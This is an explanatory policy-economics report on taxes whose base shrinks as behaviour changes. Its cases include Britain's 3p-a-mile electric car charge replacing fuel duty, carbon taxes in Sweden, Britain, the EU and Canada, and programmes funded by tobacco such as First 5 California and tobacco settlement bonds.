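The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that fuel duty revenue will fall to zero in the long run. The loss is modest relative to the public finances as a whole. Over the half-century the report covers, its baseline projection shows public spending, excluding debt interest, rising from 40 to 49 per cent of GDP, mostly because of health care and pensions.

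### Three pence a mile

Britain will tax electric cars by distance from April 2028. HM Treasury's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) sets the rate at 3p a mile for battery and hydrogen cars and 1.5p for plug-in hybrids, which also burn taxed fuel. The rates will rise each year with consumer prices. The tax on the average battery car, driven 8,500 miles, will be £255 in the first year. That is roughly half the fuel duty on a petrol or diesel car driven the same distance. Drivers of petrol and diesel cars also pay value added tax on the duty, which widens the gap.

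The government chose a simple way to collect the charge. When drivers renew their annual vehicle tax, they will report their odometer reading and estimate their mileage for the year ahead. They can pay at once or spread the cost, and will settle any difference between estimated and actual mileage after the next reading. Annual roadworthiness tests already record most cars' mileage, so officials can check the figures. The charge should cover about 5.6 million vehicles in 2028–29.

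In its July 2026 consultation response, *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026), the government defends the charge on the ground that electric car users pay no equivalent tax on how much they drive. BVRLA (2026), a trade body for vehicle rental and leasing firms, reports that the government received 5,133 responses and kept the rates and start date unchanged. Some practical problems remain. A seller can settle the outstanding charge before a sale, but a system for automatic refunds when a car changes hands will not be ready for the launch. Miles driven abroad will also count towards the charge.

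The OECD recommends distance charges partly because drivers change their mileage less readily than their fuel use, which makes mileage a more stable tax base. The British charge should have that advantage. But the OECD also values distance charges because they can vary by place and time and can apply to everyone who drives in a country. A flat charge on odometer readings can do neither. Drivers will pay the same rate on an empty country road as in a city at rush hour, and British drivers will pay for miles driven in France, while French visitors will not pay the charge in Britain.

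The OBR forecast the following yield in November 2025, in billions of pounds.

| | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | 2030–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody changed behaviour | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| After expected changes in behaviour | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The charge will roughly replace lost fuel duty for the first few years. In the October 2026 forecast, it raises just over £2 billion by 2031–32, about as much as fuel duty revenue will have fallen from its peak. After that, the shortfall grows. By 2050–51, when more than nine in ten cars should be fully electric, the charge should raise about £7 billion in today's prices, or 0.15 per cent of GDP. Fuel duty revenue will have fallen by about 0.6 per cent of GDP over the previous two decades, so the charge will replace only about a quarter of the loss.

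Most of the shortfall arises because the rate is half the equivalent fuel duty and the charge leaves out vans, lorries and other vehicles, which provide 40 per cent of fuel duty revenue. Half of the remaining 60 per cent is 30 per cent, which is close to the OBR's figure. To recover the whole loss from cars alone, the government would need to charge about 12p a mile, around twice the duty on a petrol car today, even if nobody drove less. Including vans and lorries would be an easier way to close much of the gap.

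### Raising money from the cars people are meant to buy

A tax on driving an electric car makes owning one less attractive. The OBR estimates that the charge will reduce electric car sales by about 440,000 up to 2030–31, and that other measures in the same budget will offset 320,000 of those lost sales. The net loss is 120,000, which the Treasury puts at 2 per cent of expected sales. This implies total expected sales of about six million, so the charge on its own would cut them by about 7 per cent.

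Press reports give different figures partly because some quote the loss before the offset and others the loss after it. The original document also mistakenly put the offset at 130,000, which would have left a net loss of 310,000. The OBR corrected it the same day.

As offsetting measures, the government raised from £40,000 to £50,000 the price above which electric cars pay a supplement to their annual tax, at a cost of £0.5 billion in 2030–31, and expanded its purchase grants by an average of £0.3 billion a year until 2029–30. A Treasury minister committed 80 per cent of the early revenue to supporting electric cars, including £1.3 billion for grants and £200 million for charging points, in a letter to members of parliament summarised in the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Exchequer Secretary, HM Treasury* (2026).

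A mileage charge on electric cars falls on every owner every year, including those who bought long ago, whereas a grant goes only to someone choosing a car now. A pound spent on grants should therefore affect sales more than a pound collected in charges, so there is a case for taxing electric cars and returning most of the money to buyers. The grants will also take a smaller share of the revenue over time, because the number of electric cars on the road will grow faster than the number sold each year. For the first few years, though, the Treasury will have little new money for other spending.

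Britain also has a zero-emission vehicle mandate, which requires manufacturers to make electric cars a rising share of their sales, reaching 80 per cent in 2030. The mandate can drive the switch to electric cars while the mileage charge raises revenue, if each policy is assigned to the target it influences most. When the charge weakens demand for electric cars, manufacturers must cut their price or sell fewer petrol cars to comply, so part of the cost falls on manufacturers. The OBR still expects the charge to reduce electric car sales, and the Treasury concedes that some people may keep their petrol and diesel cars for longer, which would raise emissions.

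Corrective tax theory supports some charge on electric cars because, as the OECD points out, accidents, congestion, noise and road damage would continue even if every vehicle were electric. Ideally, electric and petrol drivers would both pay for those harms, and petrol drivers would also pay for the harm from burning fuel. The difference between the two taxes is what matters for the choice of car, and British policy is on course to narrow it. If petrol duty stays frozen at about 6p a mile while the electric charge starts at 3p and rises by 2 per cent a year, the gap will fall from 3p to 2.2p by 2040, or about 1.7p after inflation.

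Raising fuel duty would both increase revenue and strengthen the incentive to switch to electric cars, at least while most cars still run on petrol or diesel. The mileage charge increases revenue but weakens that incentive. A government that wanted both would start with fuel duty and bring in the mileage charge as the number of petrol cars declined. Sixteen years of postponed increases suggest that the obstacle to raising fuel duty is political.

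### Norway, the United States and Slovenia

Norway made electric cars cheaper by exempting them from taxes on other cars, including value added tax (VAT) at 25 per cent. The policy worked, so the exemptions became expensive. In 2024 about 89 per cent of new cars, some 114,000, were electric. By then the VAT exemption covered only the first 500,000 kroner of the price, so it was worth up to 125,000 kroner a car, or at most about 14 billion kroner in total. The OECD notes that full exemptions of this kind probably benefit mainly high-income households, who can afford such cars.

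The government has withdrawn the tax breaks in stages. In 2023 it began charging a purchase tax based on weight, and VAT on the part of the price above 500,000 kroner. In 2026 it lowered the VAT threshold to 300,000. On a car that costs 600,000 kroner before tax, VAT went from nothing to 25,000 kroner and then to 75,000. The electric share of new cars still rose to about 96 per cent in 2025, though some people bought early to avoid the next increase, which raised the figure a little. Norway also kept heavy purchase taxes on petrol and diesel cars, which is probably the main reason it could tax electric cars more without losing buyers. Britain has no purchase tax on that scale.

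The United States has the same problem as Britain, although only about 2 per cent of its cars are electric. The federal Highway Trust Fund pays for roads and public transport mainly out of fuel taxes, and Congress has left the tax on petrol at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the tax is now worth about 8 cents in 1993 money. Since 2008 Congress has transferred about $275 billion into the fund, mostly from general taxation, and in 2025 the Congressional Budget Office expected the fund's highway account to run out of money in 2028.

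In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a yearly fee of $250 on electric cars, but the Senate dropped it. Someone who drives a petrol car 11,000 miles a year at 25 miles to the gallon pays about $81 in federal fuel tax, so an electric car owner would have paid about three times as much. A fee of that size would have discouraged people from switching to electric cars, yet it would have replaced little of the lost fuel tax revenue because there are so few electric cars to charge. Someone who drives 2,000 miles a year would also have paid the same as someone who drives 20,000.

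The OECD simulated how revenue from taxes on private cars in Slovenia would change up to 2050. Its model divides the tax base into energy, vehicles and distance driven, so a change in technology can shrink one part without affecting the others. If tax policy stayed the same, revenue from the fuel that private cars use would fall by 56 per cent between 2017 and 2050. The OECD proposed a gradual shift from taxing fuel to taxing distance.

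Slovenia has not taken that step for cars. In December 2021 it replaced its motorway sticker with an electronic pass, but drivers still pay for access for a fixed period, however far they drive. The OECD cites evidence that such passes have raised less in Europe than comparable distance charges. Nobody can yet test the 56 per cent figure, because it depends on assumptions about cars that manufacturers have not yet built. Britain's projected fall, from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of GDP in twenty years, is much steeper.

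### How past forecasts turned out

British forecasters first underestimated the growth in electric car sales and then overestimated it. The electric share of new car sales rose from 0.5 per cent in 2017–18 to 13.6 per cent in 2021–22, repeatedly beating official forecasts. In March 2022 the OBR sharply raised its forecast to 59.6 per cent by 2026–27. Growth slowed almost immediately, as interest rates rose and the price gap with petrol cars narrowed more slowly.

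| Forecast made in | Electric share expected in 2027 |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 67% |
| November 2023 | 38% |

The lower forecast followed the minimum shares in the government's mandate, and even that may prove too high. *November new car market struggles ahead of Budget drag on demand*, from the British motor industry's trade body, SMMT, gives an electric share of 22.7 per cent for the first eleven months of 2025, against a target of 28 per cent. Manufacturers can miss the headline target and still comply, because the rules let them trade allowances and borrow against later years.

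CiTTi Magazine's *EV adoption to cost £13bn a year in lost fuel duty income* reports a 2023 OBR warning that the switch to electric cars would cost £13 billion a year by 2030. At the time, the OBR still expected two-thirds of new cars to be electric by 2027. The £13 billion is a comparison with a world without the switch, so it cannot be checked directly against receipts. But the latest forecast puts receipts in 2031–32 at about £25 billion, slightly more than in 2026–27, and the loss is clearly arriving later than the OBR warned.

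Fuel duty has consistently raised less than forecast, even though slower uptake of electric cars should have increased receipts. The shortfall is largely because ministers kept cancelling the duty increases that the forecasts assumed. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, so each forecast includes the next promised rise, however many earlier ones have been cancelled. When the OBR cut its forecast of electric car uptake in November 2023, it raised its forecast of fuel duty by an average of £0.7 billion a year. By its latest estimate, cancelling the next rise would cost £4 billion a year, nearly six times as much.

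## Carbon taxes: rising rates on a shrinking base

Revenue from a carbon tax can grow for years while emissions fall, as long as the rate rises faster than emissions decline. Suppose a country emits 100 units and cuts 4 units every year, reaching zero in year 25. The tax starts at 50 a unit and rises by 8 per cent a year.

| Year | Rate | Emissions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
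| 5 | 73 | 80 | 5,880 |
| 10 | 108 | 60 | 6,480 |
| 12 | 126 | 52 | 6,550 |
| 15 | 159 | 40 | 6,340 |
| 20 | 233 | 20 | 4,660 |
| 25 | 342 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks in year 12. It is still slightly above its starting level in year 19, when about three-quarters of the emissions have gone, but it falls to zero in year 25. The annual cut of 4 units is 4 per cent of emissions in the first year and 20 per cent of what remains in year 20. Because that percentage keeps growing, a steady percentage increase in the rate eventually can't offset it. The date of the peak depends heavily on how fast the rate rises. At 6 per cent a year revenue peaks in year 8, at 10 per cent it peaks in year 14 or 15, and at less than about 4 per cent it falls from the start.

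Real carbon taxes are less tidy, mainly because governments keep changing what they cover.

### Sweden since 1991

Sweden introduced its carbon tax in 1991 at SEK 250 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2026 the rate on coal and natural gas is SEK 1,520, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax*. By 2024 the country's greenhouse gas emissions were 33 per cent below their 1990 level, Johnson reported for Reuters.

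*Looking Back on 30 Years of Carbon Taxes in Sweden* (Jonsson, Ydstedt and Asen, 2020) reports that revenue from the tax rose until about 2004, helped by a rate that tripled from around SEK 300 to SEK 900 in four years. Revenue then held steady until 2010 and slipped to SEK 22.2 billion in 2019, about 1 per cent of all Swedish tax revenue.

Policy caused some of that slippage. Since 2011 Sweden has exempted industrial plants in the European Union's emissions trading system from the carbon tax (Ryner 2022, *Energi- och miljöskatter i Sverige och internationellt*). Those plants kept emitting but needed allowances instead of paying the tax. The EU gave most allowances away free until 2013, so the treasury gave up tax revenue and at first got little or nothing in return. By 2023 the carbon tax covered only about 36 per cent of Swedish emissions, according to the OECD's *Carbon pricing in Sweden*.

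Revenue rose by 15 per cent, from SEK 20.4 billion in 2020 to 23.4 billion in 2025. Over the same years the headline rate rose by 27 per cent, from SEK 1,190 to the 1,510 that the IEA's *Government Bill 1990/91:19* gives for 2025. But Swedish prices rose by about a quarter, so the rate hardly increased in real terms and real revenue fell by about 8 per cent. The fall would have looked larger if the pandemic had not reduced fuel use in 2020.

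The most recent drop in revenue, from SEK 24.6 billion in 2024 to 23.4 billion in 2025, came from biogas tax refunds rather than base erosion. According to the Government of Sweden's *Årsredovisning för staten 2025*, carbon tax revenue from petrol and oil products together rose slightly, from 23.9 to 24.2 billion, while revenue from other fuels fell from 0.7 to minus 0.8 billion. A court judgment had forced Sweden to tax biogas for a time, and once the European Commission approved the exemption again, users could claim their money back.

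Road fuel revenue is also a poor measure of emissions, because Sweden charges the tax by volume. Since 2018 it has taxed the biofuel that suppliers blend into petrol and diesel at the same rate per litre as the fossil fuel. In 2024 the government relaxed the blending requirement, so a driver who bought the same number of litres emitted more carbon but paid no extra tax. National emissions rose by about 7 per cent. Statistics Sweden's *Environmental Accounts* (2026) attributes a similar increase, on a wider measure of emissions, mainly to fossil diesel.

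A higher carbon tax does not always mean a higher price either. According to *Historik Skattesatser*, the Swedish tax agency's list of past rates, the carbon tax on standard road diesel rose by 19 per cent between October 2022 and January 2024. The government cut the separate energy tax on diesel by a larger amount, so the two taxes together fell by about 5 per cent.

Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Sweden with a weighted average of other rich countries whose transport emissions had followed Sweden's before the tax. From 1990 to 2005, Swedish transport emissions averaged about 11 per cent below this comparison. Because Sweden had also extended value added tax to petrol in 1990, Andersson attributes a cut of only about 6 per cent to the carbon tax alone, a modest reduction that left most of the tax base in place.

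Heavy industry seems to have responded less at first. Jonsson and colleagues describe research at the Stockholm School of Economics which found that, between 1990 and 2008, the sectors responsible for 70 to 75 per cent of company emissions did not cut them and may have increased them. One reason was a cap on each firm's carbon tax. A steelmaker above the cap paid nothing for another tonne, however high its total bill. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *The Effect of Carbon Pricing on Firm Emissions* (Martinsson et al., 2024), estimates that Swedish manufacturing emissions in 2015 would have been roughly 30 per cent higher without carbon pricing. The findings are compatible if firms respond to the price of one more tonne and not to their total bill, as Pigou's theory predicts.

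### Britain's tax on coal and gas power

Britain's carbon price support is a tax on the fossil fuels that power stations burn, charged on top of the price of emissions allowances. It began in April 2013 at about £5 a tonne of carbon dioxide and rose to £18 in 2015, where the government froze it. By 2025, inflation had reduced the value of that £18 to about £13 in 2016 money.

Coal supplied about 40 per cent of British electricity in 2012 and 9 per cent in 2016. The last coal power station closed in September 2024. Receipts from the tax peaked at a little over £1 billion a year in the mid-2010s and have since fallen by more than half.

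The tax base shrank even when gas power, which is also taxed, replaced coal power. A coal plant emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and so pays about £16. A modern gas plant emits a little under 0.4 tonnes and pays about £7. The treasury therefore loses more than half of its revenue on each megawatt-hour that switches from coal to gas, and all of it when wind replaces gas.

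Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, compared Britain's power sector with a synthetic one built from other European countries. British emissions were 20 to 26 per cent lower on average between 2013 and 2017, and Leroutier attributes at least four-fifths of that gap to the tax. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2022), in *How effective is carbon pricing?*, found a cut of only about 6 per cent between 2013 and 2016. Without a comparison country, they trained a machine-learning model on the behaviour of British power plants and used it to predict what each would have produced without the tax.

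The second method mainly captures changes in how often existing plants run, while the first also includes coal plant closures, which probably explains much of the difference. For a revenue forecast, the larger estimate is more relevant, since a closed plant never pays the tax again. But a synthetic comparison also picks up anything else that happened only in Britain, and European air quality rules were pushing old coal plants to close at about the same time.

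The British tax probably eroded its base faster than the Swedish one because power companies could switch from coal to existing gas plants within hours, while Swedish motorists had to buy another car.

### The EU's falling cap

The EU's emissions trading system sets a cap on emissions that falls every year, and the market sets the price of allowances. The table gives approximate prices and the revenue from auctioning allowances.

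| Year | Average price per tonne | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | €4–5 | €3.6 billion |
| 2018 | €16 | €14 billion |
| 2022 | €80 | €39 billion |
| 2023 | €84 | €44 billion |
| 2024 | €65 | €39 billion |

Between 2013 and 2023 revenue grew about twelvefold, although emissions from the power stations and factories in the system fell by about a third. In 2024 the price dropped by more than a fifth, but revenue fell by only about a tenth because governments sold more allowances. They did so partly by bringing forward sales from later in the decade to pay for energy projects, which will leave them with fewer allowances to sell then.

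Income can swing widely from year to year. Sweden received about SEK 1.5 billion from the auctions in 2020 and 3.7 billion in 2024, but only 2.7 billion in 2025. A body with a fixed budget would find such swings hard to manage without reserves.

For a while, the number of allowances on sale can fall more slowly than the cap, because the EU is gradually ending the free allowances it gives to industries such as steel and cement. It is also introducing a carbon levy on imports of such goods. Sweden's environmental protection agency, Naturvårdsverket, expects the levy on imports to Sweden to raise SEK 1.0 to 2.2 billion in 2026 and 2.7 to 4.1 billion in 2034. The European Commission has proposed that the EU keep three-quarters of the levy revenue. The new revenue will come from a wider base, so it should not count as evidence that the old base is stable.

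Under rules adopted in 2023, the cap falls by roughly the same number of tonnes each year and reaches zero around the end of the 2030s, much as emissions do in the worked example. Once the number of allowances has halved, the price must be twice as high to raise the same revenue, unless governments auction a larger share of the allowances. Revenue becomes steadily harder to sustain as the cap falls further.

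The best causal estimates of the EU emissions trading system's effect come from years when the price was low, so they are not a safe guide to how firms respond to a price of €60 or €80. Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) matched covered plants in four countries with similar plants too small for the system to cover, and found that the covered plants emitted about 10 per cent less between 2005 and 2012. Bayer and Aklin (2020), using a synthetic control for whole sectors, put the reduction at 3.8 per cent of the EU's total emissions between 2008 and 2016.

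A review by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes worldwide. Most schemes had cut emissions by 5 to 21 per cent, or by 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. Emissions in the EU system have roughly halved since 2005. If the carbon price has had a typical effect, most of that decline had other causes, such as subsidies for wind and solar power. The revenue base can therefore keep shrinking even if the carbon price stops rising.

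### How Canada lost its revenue

British Columbia introduced a carbon tax on fuels in 2008 at C$10 a tonne, and by 2024 the rate was C$80. The federal government charged the same rate in provinces without an equivalent scheme. On 1 April 2025 both governments stopped charging consumers, giving up more than C$10 billion a year from the federal charge and more than C$2 billion a year from the provincial tax.

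Canada ended its consumer carbon tax for political reasons, while Canadians were still burning petrol and gas. The federal rate was due to rise to C$95 on the day the tax ended, so revenue would almost certainly have kept growing. Living costs had jumped after the pandemic, and the opposition Conservatives campaigned to abolish the tax. The Liberal government weakened its own case in 2023 by exempting heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces. British Columbia's premier promised in 2024 to drop the province's consumer tax if the federal government no longer required it. Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, set the federal consumer rate at zero on his first day in office. Carbon pricing for large industrial emitters continued.

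The government had returned about 90 per cent of the federal revenue to households, but this did not keep the charge in place. Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed Canadians and found that many either did not know they received a rebate or underestimated its size. Drivers saw the price of petrol every week, while the rebate arrived four times a year.

The tax had a modest effect on emissions, at least in the years with good studies. Murray and Rivers, in a 2015 review, put British Columbia's emissions 5 to 15 per cent below what they would have been without the tax. Pretis (2022), in *Does a Carbon Tax Reduce CO2 Emissions?*, compared the province with others and found a cut of about 5 per cent in transport emissions but no clear effect on the total. On either estimate, at least 85 per cent of the tax base remained. An agency that depends on such a levy may face a bigger risk from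 a change of government than from success in cutting the harm.

### When carbon revenue should peak

Projected carbon tax revenue for a country on its way to net zero usually rises and then falls, as in the worked example. The OBR's 2021 report on fiscal risks models a carbon tax on the whole British economy, with emissions reaching net zero by 2050. Revenue grows while the government phases in the tax, then dwindles over the following decades. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2023 also projects that carbon revenue will rise and then fall. Both projections assume that governments keep raising the price for decades and extend it to emissions that are now exempt. The histories of British fuel duty and the Canadian carbon charge give reason to doubt the first assumption.

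Projections for the United States over a single decade show no peak in revenue at moderate tax rates. *Taxing Externalities* (Kotchen 2022) summarises results from 11 models of the American economy. On average, a tax of $25 a tonne cuts emissions over the 2020s by 18 per cent and raises about $103 billion a year. A tax of $50 cuts them by 29 per cent and raises about $170 billion. Doubling the rate increases revenue by about 65 per cent, which suggests that revenue would keep growing at rates somewhat above $50. These models do not require the country to reach net zero, so they do not show what happens as the last emissions disappear.

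Net zero allows some emissions to continue if something removes an equal amount of carbon dioxide from the air. Let *E* be emissions and *S* removals. If the government pays for removals at the same rate *t* that it charges for emissions, its net revenue is

*t* × (*E* − *S*).

If the government taxes emissions and pays for removals at the same price, it collects no net revenue at net zero, whatever the rate. The same is true if it instead lets emitters avoid the tax by buying removals. It can raise money at net zero only if it taxes each ton emitted at a higher rate than it pays for each ton removed. Once removals exceed emissions, a single price would make the system lose money.

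It is uncertain when revenue will peak, because that depends on technology and the decisions of future legislators as well as on the tax. This is one reason Marron and Morris expect it to be hard to match carbon tax revenue exactly with cuts in other taxes.

### Comparing the benefit with the money taken

Kotchen argues that economists pay too little attention to how much money a corrective tax collects. They usually treat revenue as neither a gain nor a loss to society, because the government can spend it or give it back. People who distrust the government may see it as a cost. Kotchen therefore wants every study of a corrective tax to report the ratio

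welfare gain ÷ extra tax revenue,

where the welfare gain is the harm avoided minus what buyers and sellers lose by cutting back.

In the example from earlier sections, where *B* = 100 − *t*, a severe harm of 80 a unit and a mild one of 20 both lead to revenue of 1,600 at the corrective rate. Correcting the severe harm gives a welfare gain of 3,200, so the ratio of gain to revenue is 2. Correcting the mild one gives a gain of 200 and a ratio of only 0.125. If administration, or people's dislike of taxes, makes each unit of revenue cost κ, the tax is worth having only when the ratio exceeds κ. With κ at 0.2, the tax on the severe harm is easily worth having, but the tax on the mild harm is not.

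Kotchen estimates the ratio for an American carbon tax of $50 a tonne, assuming that each tonne does $50 of climate damage. The last column of the table shows the percentage by which use of the fuel falls when the carbon tax rises by 1 per cent.

| Fuel | Welfare gain per dollar of revenue | Response to the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12.1 | 1.15 |
| Natural gas | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Diesel | 0.05 | 0.06 |
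| Petrol | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| All four | about 0.9 | – |

In Kotchen's central case, coal revenue peaks at a tax of about $30. At $50, raising the tax reduces coal use by a larger percentage than the tax rises, so revenue from coal falls. Revenue from the other fuels is still rising, so total revenue can keep growing while coal, which provides most of the benefit, drops out of the base.

Across all four fuels, the tax raises $152 billion a year and brings a welfare gain of about $132 billion. At rates below $40, the gain exceeds the revenue, so the tax would be worth having even if the government wasted every dollar it collected. But much of the gain comes from reducing local air pollution, which accounts for $127 of the $223 of harm that Kotchen attributes to each ton of coal. The model also treats each fuel separately, so it leaves out the switch from coal to gas that mattered so much in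 Britain.

The figure for petrol is negative because existing American taxes, at 56 cents a gallon, slightly exceed the 53 cents of pollution damage. Kotchen leaves out congestion and accidents, and including them would strengthen the case for a higher petrol tax.

A high ratio of benefits to revenue is a good argument for a tax, but it does not mean the income will be dependable, because the strong response that raises the ratio also shrinks the base. When a government wants money as well as less harm, a low ratio may be acceptable. Kotchen makes this point about London's congestion charge, which was also meant to pay for public transport. The charge's benefits were about equal to its revenue in the first year and about 70 per cent of revenue in the second.

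Kotchen also tries a version that charges each fuel only the amount by which the carbon tax exceeds the existing taxes on it. At $50, this adds nothing to the tax on petrol and diesel. Revenue falls from $152 billion to $72 billion, while the welfare gain hardly changes. More than half of the original revenue would therefore come from a charge that does almost nothing to reduce harm. A legislature worried about opposition to new taxes could drop that charge with little environmental harm, but the treasury would lose the most reliable part of the revenue.

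## Agencies and programmes financed by an activity in decline

A national treasury that loses tobacco or carbon revenue can raise another tax, but a children's programme or regulator funded by a single source usually can't. Its finances therefore depend heavily on the formula that turns the activity into income. Four American cases with different formulas show how each one works and who pays when the activity declines, but because there are only four and they are known for this problem, they are weak evidence of how common it is.

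### A charge per unit or a fixed total

Suppose a public body needs 1,000 a year and firms do 100 units of an activity. A tax of 10 a unit raises the money. The law could instead fix the total at 1,000 and divide it among the firms in proportion to their units, which also costs them 10 a unit. The two formulas give different results once the number of units halves. The last column adds a cap of 15 on the charge per unit.

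| | Tax of 10 a unit | Fixed total | Fixed total with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge per unit, base of 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue, base of 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Charge per unit, base of 50 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Revenue, base of 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 |

The public body loses half its income under the tax. Under the fixed total, the remaining payers make up the difference. With the cap, they make up only part of it, and either taxpayers or the body itself must bear the other 250.

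The table assumes that firms ignore the higher charge. If they respond to it, a fixed total can make the charge rise steeply as demand falls. In the worked example from earlier sections, where *B* = 100 − *t*, a total of 1,600 requires a charge of 20 a unit on a base of 80. If demand falls to *B* = 90 − *t*, the charge rises to about 24. If it falls to *B* = 80 − *t*, the charge is 40 and the base is 40, half its original size, although demand at any given charge has fallen by only 20 units. If demand falls any further, no charge will raise 1,600. Fixing the total in law therefore cannot collect more than the peak revenue, and the formula is safe only while the charge is small compared with what the activity is worth to the payers.

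A fixed total also does less to discourage the activity than a tax at the same average rate. A firm with *q* of the *B* units pays *F* × *q*/*B*, where *F* is the total. If it cuts one unit, its share of the bill falls, but the charge on every remaining unit rises, including its own. With a market share of *s*, it saves only about

(*F*/*B*) × (1 − *s*).

A firm with half the market pays 10 a unit on average but saves only about 5 by cutting one. A monopolist saves nothing.

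### First 5 California

In 1998 California's voters approved Proposition 10, which taxed cigarettes at 50 cents a pack, and other tobacco products at an equivalent rate, to pay for services for children under six. According to First 5 California's *2024-25 Annual Report*, the state commission receives 20 per cent of the money and 58 county commissions share the rest in proportion to births.

This tax is a fixed amount per pack with no adjustment for inflation, so the programme lost revenue as sales fell and purchasing power as prices rose. The Columbian's *Programs at risk as taxes from smokers drop* reports that taxed sales fell from about 1.5 billion packs in 1998 to fewer than 550 million in 2022. At 50 cents a pack, revenue fell from about $750 million to $275 million, which is worth only about $150 million in 1998 money. Births in California fell by less than a quarter over roughly the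 same period, so the need for the services shrank much less than their funding.

The accounts of First 5 San Diego (2026) show the effect on one county, in millions of dollars.

| | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | 2024–25 | 2026–27 (budget) | 2029–30 (budget) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 10 tax | 22.0 | 17.6 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Backfill | 6.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Reserves at start of year | 40.5 | 40.4 | 25.4 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

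The backfill comes from another tobacco tax, Proposition 56, which raised California's cigarette tax by $2 a pack in 2017. Because the higher price would reduce smoking and so cut First 5's income, the measure set aside some of the new revenue to cover that loss, but not losses from other causes. First 5 Contra Costa's *The Next 25 Years* (2025) notes that total funding from the two sources continues to drop.

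California's ban on flavoured tobacco took effect in late 2022. First 5 San Diego's *Financial Position 2025 and Beyond* (2024) estimated that the ban would cost the county about $3 million a year, and The Columbian cites a forecast that the ban would cut First 5's tobacco revenue by 20 per cent by mid-2024. San Diego's tax income fell by 20 per cent between 2021–22 and 2023–24, but it had already fallen by 9 per cent the year before, and two more years at that pace would have produced most of that drop. The economist who prepares First 5's projections expected the ban's effect to wear off soon. San Diego budgeted for level income in 2025–26, then cut its estimate by 13 per cent.

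Families and the organisations that serve them bore most of the loss, though reserves delayed it. San Diego capped community programmes at $20.6 million a year and began looking for other funding. The state commission let its home visiting programme end in June 2025. It renewed its support for small counties, with $3 million of the $18 million going to an initiative to make the First 5 network more resilient.

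### Tobacco settlement bonds

In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states, which wanted compensation for the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to make yearly payments forever. Leaving aside some smaller adjustments, the formula is

payment = base sum × inflation index × (shipments ÷ 1997 shipments).

The index rises by 3 per cent a year or by actual inflation, whichever is higher. At 3 per cent, payments fall only if shipments drop by more than about 2.9 per cent a year (1 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.971). The Kentucky Legislature's summary also lists a reduction that can apply when companies outside the settlement gain market share.

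NAAG (2026), the national association of state attorneys general, publishes the payments, and NAAG also publishes the shipments behind them.

| Payment year | Cigarettes shipped by the original companies in the previous year | Payments to states |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 409 billion | $5.96 billion |
| 2010 | 269 billion | $6.39 billion |
| 2020 | 183 billion | $6.11 billion |
| 2022 | 171 billion | $7.33 billion |
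| 2024 | 135 billion | $5.80 billion |
| 2026 (to 21 April) | 110 billion | $5.07 billion |

For twenty years the inflation clause and scheduled increases in the base sum hid a fall of more than half in shipments. (The 2022 figure includes roughly $500 million more than usual for Illinois.) Shipments then began falling by about 10 per cent a year. At that pace, payments shrink by about 7 per cent a year even with the inflation clause, and halve in about nine years. Some of the decline came from smokers changing brands. The original companies' market share fell from 93 to 69 per cent between 1999 and 2025, while the whole market shrank by 64 per cent.

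Many governments sold their right to future tobacco settlement payments to specially created corporations, which issued bonds to pay for it. Only settlement payments back these bonds, so investors would normally take the loss if the payments fell short. Truthout's *Investors haul in nearly half the tobacco settlement cash* reports that supporters presented the sales as a way for governments to avoid risk. The sales also let governments spend the money early. The New York City Comptroller's office lists how 13 states and the District of Columbia used their bond proceeds, and ten of the 14 used at least part for budget relief.

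New York City used its bonds to pay for construction when it was close to its legal debt limit. It planned to issue about $2.8 billion but stopped at $1.2 billion in 2003, after a cigarette maker's credit rating fell and companies outside the settlement gained market share. The city's corporation restructured the debt in 2006 and again in 2017, when the existing bonds could withstand a fall in consumption of 3.7 per cent a year. The new bonds could withstand 5.1 per cent, about half the rate at which shipments have fallen since 2020.

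The forecasters also misjudged a deduction for untaxed cigarettes sold on Native American reservations. They assumed 54 million packs for 2015, but an independent investigator put the number at 175 million. The corporation used up one of its reserves in June 2025. To prevent a default, the city had agreed to let it draw on settlement money that would otherwise go to the city budget, about $12 million in 2025. The city thus chose to take back risk it had sold to investors. The comptroller's office now wants to refinance the debt without relying on tobacco money.

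The first default was in Nassau County, just outside the city. Its corporation received $14.7 million in April 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter, but owed $35.9 million of principal and $8.3 million of interest on 1 June, and it missed the principal payment. Lerner (2026), in *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment*, reports that the county's auditors think the corporation can survive only if its debt is restructured. Some of its bonds traded at 52 cents on the dollar. Analysts at the research firm MMA expect investors to get their principal back late rather than lose it, because the settlement payments never end, although a long delay is still a substantial loss.

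An analyst quoted in The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026) expects more defaults if cigarette sales keep falling at close to 10 per cent a year. Lipton (2026), in *Why tobacco bond investors must look beyond headline default risk*, expects isolated failures but no general collapse. Both could be right, because the bonds differ in their reserves and in who gets paid first.

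### The FDA's tobacco fee

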